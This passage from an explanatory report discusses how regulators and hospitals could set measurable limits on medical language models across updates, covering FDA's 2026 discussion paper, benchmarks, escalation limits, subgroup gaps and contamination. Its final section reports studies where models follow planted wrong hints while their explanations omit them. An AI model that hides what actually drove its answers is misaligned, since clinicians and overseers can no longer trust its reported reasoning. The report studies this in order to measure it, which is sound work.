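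If UpDoc does use a language model, some of the planned changes would affect it. For example, a Mandarin version has to understand Mandarin-speaking patients, and if it misunderstands a number, the dosing rules get the wrong input. The plan requires expert review and, depending on the risk, user testing, but the public summary gives no limit on how often the software may misunderstand a patient.

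The maker of the discharge assistant could borrow part of this design. A fixed rule might send the same emergency message whenever the language model records chest pain, and the maker could test that rule exactly. The maker would still need a statistical bound on how often the model fails to recognise chest pain in what a patient writes.

### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance, and FDA says it does not convey what evidence the agency expects in future applications, so it sets no numerical limit that makers must meet. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper in detail, from the viewpoint of a firm that sells services to device makers.

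The paper sorts a device's functions by risk along two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions only give information, such as a heart risk score. Functions at the next level direct a person towards an action, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the last act alone. The second axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high.

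The discharge assistant would rank high as well. It directs patients towards or away from emergency care, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make its advice count as less directive. It may also rank higher on the harm axis because its users are patients, who often can't check an answer as a clinician could. A patient may start by asking about bathing and end by asking whether to worry about a swollen leg, so FDA would assess whole conversations. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports a related concern that open-ended inputs make it harder to confine a product to its intended use.

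### Ten things to test

Before release, a device would go through two stages of evaluation. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes FDA as saying the approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". The first stage, benchmarking, consists of many tests without patients. The paper lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that fit its product. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

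| Element | What the tests would probe | Example for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation, resistance to false reassurance, and both under- and over-escalation | A sore calf becomes breathlessness in the third message |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and trick instructions, without refusing too much | A patient pleads for permission to double a painkiller |
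| Handling uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date | When is it safe to fly after surgery? |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | Ibuprofen with a blood thinner |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion | "I feel dizzy" |
| Working with numbers | Doses, units and implausible values | A temperature of 101 with no unit |
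| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user and overreliance | A frightened patient who reads poorly |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | The same message with spelling mistakes |
| Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy | Chest pain described in dialect |
| Acting through other software | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, and human checks before irreversible steps | Cancelling a follow-up appointment |

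Sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence) is not a separate element, although false reassurance and manipulation overlap with it. The faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning is not a separate element either.

FDA would test the final product as patients use it, so a supplier's published scores for its foundation model would not be enough. The maker would fix its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. The people or language model judging the answers would be independent of both the maker and the supplier.

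### Clinical confirmation and the missing limit

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether good test results carry over to real care. Innolitics lists five approaches, in rising order of rigour:

1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Run it alongside live care, with its output hidden from staff and patients.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
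5. Conduct a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

A riskier product would need a more rigorous approach, but not every product would need a prospective study.

The paper does not specify how a maker should set its acceptance criteria. Digital Health Insights asks what "good enough" would mean, and notes that human clinicians have no fixed error allowance. Without a method for choosing the criteria, two makers of similar discharge assistants could set error limits of 1% and 4% in advance and both follow the procedure.

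For outputs that have no single correct answer, the closest thing to a method in Innolitics' account is a comparison with clinicians. The standard could be the consensus of a qualified panel or the performance of a median clinician, and the choice can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a panel agrees that all 600 test messages describe emergencies. If the median clinician, working alone, misses nine of them and Version B misses six, Version B does better than the median clinician but falls short of the panel. FDA also asks how many cases such studies should include, which affects how strict any limit is in practice.

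### After release, and when the supplier changes the model

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker might repeat the benchmarks against the original thresholds, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. When the maker modifies the device, it could retest the same capabilities. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one way to arrange this in advance.

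Innolitics supports trading studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, and may bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. This argument is reasonable for unforeseen failures but weaker for rare and severe ones. Suppose one message in fifty describes an emergency and version B misses 3% of emergencies. It would then miss an emergency in about one of every 1,700 messages, and a random sample of 500 messages would have about a three-in-four chance of containing no missed emergencies. A test on 600 emergency messages before release would find about 18 on average.

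The paper also includes a question about how to handle changes that a supplier makes to its foundation model. In October 2024, Innolitics had suggested to FDA repeating a performance test every night in case a supplier changed its model without notice. This could shorten the time that patients spend with an untested model. How often to repeat such tests depends partly on how quickly they can detect a harmful change.

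Another proposal is a voluntary "master file", in which the developer of a foundation model would give the FDA confidential information about the model's architecture, training data and known failures in health care, and about the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

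For the discharge assistant, the commitment to announce updates would be the most useful part, because it would give the maker time to test version B. But a supplier may see little reason to join. FDA acknowledges the "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the scheme useful. Comments on the paper close on 19 October 2026.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act deals with planned changes much more briefly. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it, and a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the developer determined the changes and their effect on performance at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

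Version B might not qualify for that exemption, because replacing a foundation model is different from letting a system continue to learn. A planned replacement could still fall outside the Act's general definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. However, the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. As in the United States, the developer proposes the figure, and the Act requires the developer to declare it in the instructions for use. An exemption under the AI Act doesn't remove the separate requirements for changes in the EU's medical device rules.

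In the United Kingdom, the joint guiding principles on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are not binding. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers to find out how existing device rules apply to new AI products.

### Tools outside device law

All these rules depend on whether a product is a medical device. In the United States, that depends mainly on what the maker intends it to do. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), AI for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is a device, while FDA does not typically regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness. FDA probably would not regulate a program that only transcribes clinical notes, but it could if the program also suggested diagnoses. US law also excludes some software that gives recommendations to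 health professionals, if they can review the basis for the recommendations themselves. The discharge assistant could not rely on that exclusion because it advises patients.

The boundary of FDA regulation is still unclear for many products. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) criticises FDA for not explaining which generative AI functions are devices, or which device functions it would choose not to regulate actively.

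A tool outside device law can still cause harm. If a transcription program drops the "no" from "no known allergy to penicillin", a patient may go without the best antibiotic. If it adds a "no" to the record of a patient who is allergic, the mistake could be fatal. FDA would not review a limit on such errors before the program's next update. The hospital and the vendor would have to agree on one, and the hospital would need a contract that gives it notice of updates, time to test them and the right to keep the old version if the new one fails.

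## Which measures of accuracy and harm can carry a bound?

A hospital and a vendor must choose what to measure before they can agree on a limit. A usable measure must meet three requirements. Different people who score the same replies must arrive at nearly the same figure. A worse figure must mean more danger to patients. The figure must also mean the same thing for the candidate as for the incumbent, even if the candidate writes longer replies, words its advice differently or was trained on newer data. Several well-known measures of medical AI fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

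### Exam scores

Multiple-choice exams are the easiest to score because a computer only has to compare letters. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) cites GPT-4 scores on sample questions for the US medical licensing exam of 84%, and 87% when the prompt included five examples. The score is repeatable as long as the maker keeps the prompt fixed.

Accuracy on test questions is only weakly linked to harm. A question about a rare enzyme defect counts as much as one about a blood clot. The question's writer has also picked out the facts that matter, which a worried patient may not do.

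An exam score can still reveal a broken update. If version B scored ten points below version A, the maker would want to know why before asking clinicians to read hundreds of replies. Patil and colleagues recommend using benchmark scores for coarse screening at most.

### Rubric scores for open answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests written replies. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped to develop its 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. A language model decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the positive points available. The overall score is the average of these scores and is clipped to the range 0 to 1 (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning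 via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

A rubric score relates to harm more closely than an exam score does, but a good total can hide a dangerous reply. Suppose two versions of the discharge assistant answer the patient with the swollen calf, and a physician has written this rubric:

| Criterion (invented) | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to see a doctor today | 10 | Yes | No |
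| Says that it could be a blood clot | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about breathlessness or chest pain | 6 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to rest and raise the leg | 4 | No | Yes |
| Says when ordinary swelling should go down | 4 | No | Yes |
| Score | 30 | 16 (53%) | 20 (67%) |

The long reply scores higher even though it doesn't send her to a doctor. A 10-point penalty for that failure would reverse the order, but the maker would have to foresee every such trade-off in every rubric. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* describes a similar problem in HealthBench's results, where high averages hid unreliable behaviour in emergencies and worst-case performance was about a third lower.

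Setting a limit on a single criterion is safer. HealthBench includes 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, including one on emergency referral. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that physicians have graded 29,511 model replies against these criteria, so a maker can check its own scoring against theirs. The wording of a criterion still matters, and *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that "appropriately recommends urgent care" leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate. "Tells the patient to go to an emergency department now" leaves much less room for disagreement.

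If scores are cut off at zero, a model that already scores zero could get much worse without any change in its score. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), nearly every version of two small open models scored zero on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

Longer replies can also score higher simply because they cover more criteria. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer test of replies to clinicians, therefore adjusts its score for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. How much length matters probably depends on the models. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* found almost no correlation between length and score, but its models all wrote replies of similar average length. If version B scores higher than version A and its replies are twice as long, the maker should check whether the extra length explains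 the higher score.

### Severe errors and omissions

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around harmful advice, which they have since extended to models from mid-2026. They started with questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, changed details to keep patients from being identified, and kept ten cases in each of ten specialties. They also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right advice.

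Each case has a list of actions that a doctor might plausibly take, with 4,249 actions across all cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or below is an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or above is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the action at the extreme of the scale. In one case, the question was whether to continue a cancer patient's drug after a recent severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it with extra medication to prevent a reaction.

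Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who never recommended anything, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

That comparison shows why a bound on false or dangerous statements is not enough, since an adviser who recommends nothing makes no errors of commission. If the discharge assistant correctly explains how to raise a swollen leg but never mentions clots, its reply contains no false statement. The maker needs to list what each reply must include before testing begins, and to set a bound on how often replies omit a life-saving item.

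Omissions are harder to score consistently than wrong statements. The language model that graded NOHARM agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it. A maker has to decide in advance whether "get help if things get worse" counts as a warning about breathlessness, and how to score a missing reply. In *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions, seven of GPT-5.2's results are blank because the model gave no response. A patient with chest pain who gets no reply has not received the emergency number, so the maker should count a blank as a failure.

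A new model can also make recommendations that an old list doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues compiled their list of actions from the suggestions of eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the benchmark scores only recommendations that match an item on the list. If version B gave a new kind of dangerous advice, the benchmark might not count it, so someone has to read the recommendations that don't match any item.

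NOHARM's headline score combines mild, moderate and severe errors with weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, which is a sensible criterion for comparing models. But a bound on this score would let version B offset a new severe omission by fixing three moderate ones, which a bound on the number of severe errors would not allow.

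### Why escalation needs two limits

If the only limit were on missed emergencies, an assistant that sends every patient to hospital would pass. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* that such an assistant would be 50% accurate on their test, in which 25 of 50 invented patients needed emergency care. The other 25 would be sent to hospital needlessly.

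The table applies the discharge assistant's two limits to 600 emergencies and 600 messages about ordinary recovery.

| Invented results | Emergencies missed (limit 6) | Needless referrals (limit 60) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that sends everyone to hospital | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Version A | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Version B | 14 | 20 | 34 |

Version B makes 20 fewer errors than version A, so a single limit on total errors would favour it, but it misses more than three times as many emergencies. With separate limits on missed emergencies and needless referrals, version B fails the first and the program that sends everyone to hospital fails the second.

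A 10% limit on needless referrals still allows many of them, because most patients who write in are recovering normally. If one message in fifty describes an emergency, 10,000 messages contain 200 emergencies and 9,800 ordinary questions. An assistant exactly at both limits would send 198 patients to hospital correctly and 980 needlessly. Some of the patients sent needlessly may ignore the next warning. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review that was not limited to language models, describes one study in which 53% of the patients whom the tool had judged to be emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

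Recent models seem more likely to err towards caution in some settings. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, which tested a task close to the discharge assistant's, all three models recognised every case in the most urgent category. ChatGPT over-escalated 15% of all cases, and OpenEvidence, a tool that searches medical literature, over-escalated 20%. Other tests found more missed emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-escalated 4.7% of all respiratory questions but 8% of the high-risk ones, and Grok 4.1 under-escalated 13.3% and 22%. A limit on the overall rate would therefore become easier to meet if the maker added lower-risk questions to the test.

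A model that meets both escalation limits can still give unsafe advice in the rest of a reply. In the urology test, four of six models sent every emergency to hospital in all three runs, but all six gave at least one reply with a dangerous error, a category that includes unsafe advice on self-treatment. The discharge assistant therefore also needs a limit on severe errors.

### How the form of the answer changes the result

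*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and a relative's reassurance, and the product was asked to choose one of four levels of urgency. It chose too low a level in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, or 51.6%.

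Those 64 responses came from only four cases, two about worsening asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The two asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a further test on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the product missed no emergencies in 128 responses.

The product also over-escalated 64.8% of the non-urgent responses, mostly by one level, to a scheduled doctor's appointment. It sent none of those patients to an emergency department. The over-escalation rate would have been zero under the discharge assistant's definition, which counts only needless trips to hospital.

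Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six general models on the original versions of the same cases. On the four emergency cases, the models under-escalated 17% of the time in the original question format. The rate was 50% when the case was written like a patient's message and the model answered freely, and 21% when the model had to answer the same message with a single letter.

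All the free-text failures were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scorers categorised as "within 24–48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to go to hospital also depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The discharge assistant's maker faces the same problem with the swollen calf. "See a doctor today" might be right, but it fails under a rule that accepts only "go to the emergency department now". The rule has to specify which answers are acceptable for each case.

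Changing the form of the test affects some models more than others. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 multiple-choice answers and in all 25 free-text answers. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both forms. If the maker replaced Claude with Gemini and tested with multiple choice, the rate of emergency care recommendations for this case would appear to fall from 100% to 0%, even though both models would give patients the right advice in free text. Across the full set of 60 cases, free text scored slightly worse than the original form, so neither form always produces higher scores. The maker should test version B in the form that patients will see.

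### Stated confidence

Some products attach a confidence figure to their answers. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. To measure this, the tester groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

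Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 with 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

Calibration error is easy to recalculate, but a low value does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. If a model is right 90% of the time and claims 90% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence does not show which answers to doubt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that stated confidence is sensitive to the prompt, so a new prompt could change the calibration error without changing any advice. Version B might also express confidence only through its tone, which would leave no numbers to compare with version A's.

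A limit makes more sense if the product acts on the model's confidence. Suppose the discharge assistant passes a message to a nurse whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. The maker can then set a limit on severe errors in the replies that no nurse sees. It also needs a limit on the share of messages passed on, because a model whose confidence is always below 80% would send everything to the nurse.

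### Patient subgroups

A good overall result can hide worse results for some patients. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots on questions about depression in older people, and the chatbots under-escalated 10% to 22% of the time. Of the replies that called for a crisis response, only 13% to 40% contained every element the testers required. A discharge test made up mostly of wound questions would miss this weakness, even if many of the hospital's patients were over 75.

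A requirement of "no significant difference" between groups is too easy to meet when the test is small. Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-escalation in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about white patients. The difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-escalated in four of eight responses about Black patients and one of eight about white patients. If race made no difference and the responses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time.

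A usable bound limits the largest gap between groups that is consistent with the data. If the hospital accepts a gap of at most 5 points, a test that cannot rule out a gap of 14 points does not show that the model meets the limit, whether or not the measured gap is statistically significant. Smaller groups therefore need many more cases than they would get in a single overall test.

Ramaswamy and colleagues changed only the stated race or sex in a case. This isolates the model's reaction to the label, and the maker can repeat the test exactly for version B. However, it does not measure the effect of how patients write. A patient who describes chest pain in dialect or in a second language may get worse advice without mentioning their background, so the test also needs messages written by such patients.

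### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. It is contaminated when a model has seen the test questions or their answers during training. Either problem can weaken a limit that was reasonable two years earlier.

Suppose a hospital had required 85% on licensing questions in 2024, when that was close to GPT-4's score. Leading models now score near the ceiling on such questions, as Patil and colleagues note, so the limit would rarely block one. A limit can also become loose on a test that is far from saturated. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives models 100 tasks in a hospital record system. The best model in its May 2026 results, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% at the first attempt, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.4. A limit of 25% set for GPT-5.4 would therefore have been loose one release later.

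Scores on HealthBench Hard were also below the maximum in 2025. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a score of 0.68 for DR. INFO, a clinical assistant that searches medical literature, and 0.40–0.46 for GPT-5 without literature search. The paper attributes the GPT-5 figure to an OpenAI evaluation from May 2025, three months before GPT-5 was released, so at least the attribution is wrong.

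HealthBench Professional contains 525 tasks, which OpenAI selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also publishes the benchmark.

| Test | Best result | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing-style exam questions | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| Urology emergencies sent to hospital (August 2026) | 100%, for four of six models | None on these 25 emergencies |
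| Potentially severe errors in NOHARM (mid-2026) | 2.9% of cases | Some |
| HealthBench Hard (2025 models) | 0.68 out of 1 | Considerable |
| *PhysicianBench* (May 2026) | 46.3% of tasks | More than half |

A limit that every version passes is still useful if a dangerous version would fail it. A test made up of textbook emergencies can be too easy for that: ChatGPT Health would have scored perfectly on one, despite failing half the time on worsening asthma and early ketoacidosis. The maker can keep such a test useful by adding emergencies that are harder to recognise and setting a limit for them before testing the next version.

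When a model scores close to the maximum, some of its remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to look again at 15 disputed responses, and the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. On cases like these, version B could score lower because its answers moved closer to good clinical judgement.

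Contamination is more dangerous than saturation because it can look like progress. If the maker set its limit in 2024 using public questions, version A may have finished training before those questions appeared, while version B may have trained on them. Version B would then score higher than version A without giving better advice, and it would pass both an absolute limit and a non-inferiority margin. This can happen without any dishonesty by suppliers. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* openly describes training models on 2,000 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics, with other conversations held back for testing.

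Wu and colleagues publicly released 30% of NOHARM's cases and kept 70% private. To see what contamination would look like, they put the public cases and their recommended answers into one model's input and trained another model on them. Both models became almost perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main evaluation showed this pattern.

The discharge assistant's maker could copy this design by keeping most of its test messages in a sealed set and watching for a candidate that does much better on the rest than on the sealed set. The sealed messages still pass through the supplier's computers when version B answers them. Wu and colleagues asked the companies behind the clinical search tools not to retain the data, and the maker needs its contract to include a promise from the supplier not to retain the messages.

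### Do good test results mean better results for patients?

A randomised trial gives strong grounds for doubt. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom short descriptions of a medical problem to imagine having at home. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and familiar websites.

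When the models worked alone from the full description, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

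Much of the loss happened in the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Models also gave different advice in response to very similar messages. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to go to hospital while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often left it out of their answer.

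Common laboratory tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several comparisons a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the task. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time, more often than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

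The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in autumn 2024, and current models may ask better questions. Its participants were also not ill. But a better model won't necessarily fix the problem, because people still decide what to tell it and what to do with its answer. Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. Those with help wrote better plans, but they left out many of the model's good suggestions and still scored below leading models working alone.

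There is less evidence from real care. The systematic review of triage tools found under-escalation rates of 2% to 17.2%, and none of its studies attributed serious harm to the tools. Three of those studies covered only 126, 581 and 877 assessments, too few to rule out rare deaths, and the lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition of under-escalation. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* reports a prospective pilot that measured how valuable physicians thought the tool was, not whether patients did better. Patil and colleagues write that large, independent prospective studies remain scarce, and that much of the published work comes from single hospitals or from vendors testing their own products.

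So a laboratory test can justify rejecting version B, but it cannot support a claim that version B helps patients. If the assistant reads a complete description of a blood clot and recommends rest, it is unlikely to give better advice to a patient who forgets to mention half of her symptoms. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a model that does well with the full description might still give that patient poor advice.

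This argument depends on the test resembling the product's real task. A maker using the multiple-choice asthma question would have rejected Gemini for a failure that did not occur in its free-text answers, and one using a limit on exam scores might reject the wrong update. The maker can add realism by including messages that leave out a vital fact and checking whether the assistant asks for it. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that the maker should also test the assistant with a small group of real people, since simulated patients make the task look easier than it is.

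Showing that an assistant benefits patients requires a clinical study that compares patients who have it with patients who have the usual leaflet and telephone number. By the time such a study is published, the version it tested will usually be out of date. Bean and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested. If a trial of version A shows a benefit, laboratory limits can give the hospital some reason to expect that version B will keep it, but only if they cover what produced the benefit. For example, if version A helped mainly by sparing patients needless trips to hospital, the limit on over-escalation would protect that benefit, but the limit on missed emergencies would not.

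## Can the faithfulness of a model's reasoning be bounded?

Clinical models often give reasons with their advice, and a hospital may want assurance that these reasons are as trustworthy after an update as they were before. Both the answer and the reasoning can be called faithful, in different senses. An answer has source faithfulness if it is supported by the documents or records given to the model. A model's reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually determined the answer.

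Either kind can fail while the other holds. Suppose a patient asks the discharge assistant when to restart her blood thinner. Her leaflet says 48 hours after surgery, but the model misreads it and replies "after 24 hours, as your leaflet says". The reasoning is faithful because the misread figure determined the answer, but the leaflet does not support the answer. Suppose instead that the patient with the swollen calf adds that her neighbour, a retired nurse, thinks it is a strain. The assistant tells her to rest and correctly quotes the leaflet's line that some swelling is normal. Without the neighbour's remark, it would have told her to see a doctor that day. Everything in the reply matches the leaflet, but the explanation leaves out what changed the advice.

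*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may correctly cite the facts that support its answer and still be unable to identify a realistic change that would call for a different one. The paper therefore warns against combining the two abilities into a single explanation score. For the same reason, the maker of the discharge assistant should score the two kinds of faithfulness separately.

### Scoring source faithfulness

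Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, tested four systems for patients recovering from surgery, all built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A larger Gemini model compared each system's 150 replies with reference answers drawn from a library of patient education material, and scored them from 1 (minimal alignment) to 5 (complete alignment, with no contradiction). A clinician also scored the replies.

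| System | Judge's mean score | Judge's correlation with the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 3.7 | 0.90 |
| Model with extra training on postoperative questions | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| Model that searches the library | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Extra training and library search | 4.6 | 0.73 |

The plain model had no safety instructions, and a third of the test questions also appeared in the data used to tune the other systems. The measured gap between the plain model and the other systems may therefore be too large.

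A mean score is a poor choice for a limit because, like a rubric total, it can hide a dangerous reply. The median was 5 for all four systems, yet even the best system's scores ranged from 1 to 5. (The paper labels these ranges as interquartile, but the mean could not be 4.6 if a quarter of the replies had scored 1.) The maker could instead limit the share of replies that contradict the leaflet, with a separate, stricter limit for doses and warning signs.

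The judge agreed least with the clinician on the best system's replies. Perhaps so many of these replies scored 5 that the scores differed too little to rank, though Prabha and colleagues suggest that automated scoring may be less reliable for complex answers. Correlation also measures only whether two raters rank replies similarly, so a judge that scored every reply one point too high could correlate perfectly with the clinician and still pass replies that should fail.

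Whether a reply counts as faithful also depends on what it is compared with. If the search finds the wrong leaflet and the model follows it exactly, the reply is faithful to that leaflet but disagrees with the reference answer. If the leaflet is out of date, a faithful reply repeats its mistake. The maker can set a limit on source faithfulness, but has to specify the source and keep the separate limits on harmful advice.

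### Inserting a hint

Reasoning faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody can simply read off what determined a model's answer. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the reply that the user sees. Either text can leave out something that mattered. The most common test plants an influence and looks for it in the explanation:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
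2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Pick out the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the explanation in those cases mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes six types of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key placed in the question's metadata. Its hints are more explicit than those in an earlier study, which, according to the paper, may make models more likely both to follow the hints and to mention them. A maker therefore has to use exactly the same hints for version A and version B.

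Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this test on 100 medical licensing questions with a blunt hint such as "The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle ones. Although Claude mentioned the hint more often, it followed wrong hints about as often as the other models.

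*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test. The study put 8,627 medical questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to two open models, R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, whose full reasoning traces anyone can read. Some questions came with a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and others with a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. The bare assertion misled every model more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after a bare assertion and 21% of the time after a fabricated claim.

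They then checked 1,153 of the questions for any mention of the hint. The open models mentioned it in 81% to 98% of their traces. In the replies that a user would see, the three models mentioned it in only 7% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the type of hint. Multiplying the share of replies that did not mention the hint by the share of those that chose the hinted answer gives a rough rate of silent influence:

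| Model | After a bare assertion | After fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 64% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1% |

These rates are slightly too high, because a model would sometimes have chosen the hinted answer anyway, but the difference between the columns is still very large. When the hint was fabricated evidence, 52% of GPT-5.4's replies didn't mention it, but almost none of those replies gave the hinted answer. So the share of replies that don't mention a hint is a poor measure of danger unless the tester also checks whether the answer changed.

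### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Testers can also alter the reasoning trace. They can cut it short at several points and have the model answer from what remains. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as it does after the full trace, the rest of the trace did not determine the answer. They can also insert a mistake, such as changing a temperature from 39.2°C to 37.2°C. If the conclusion stays the same, the model probably was not relying on that step.

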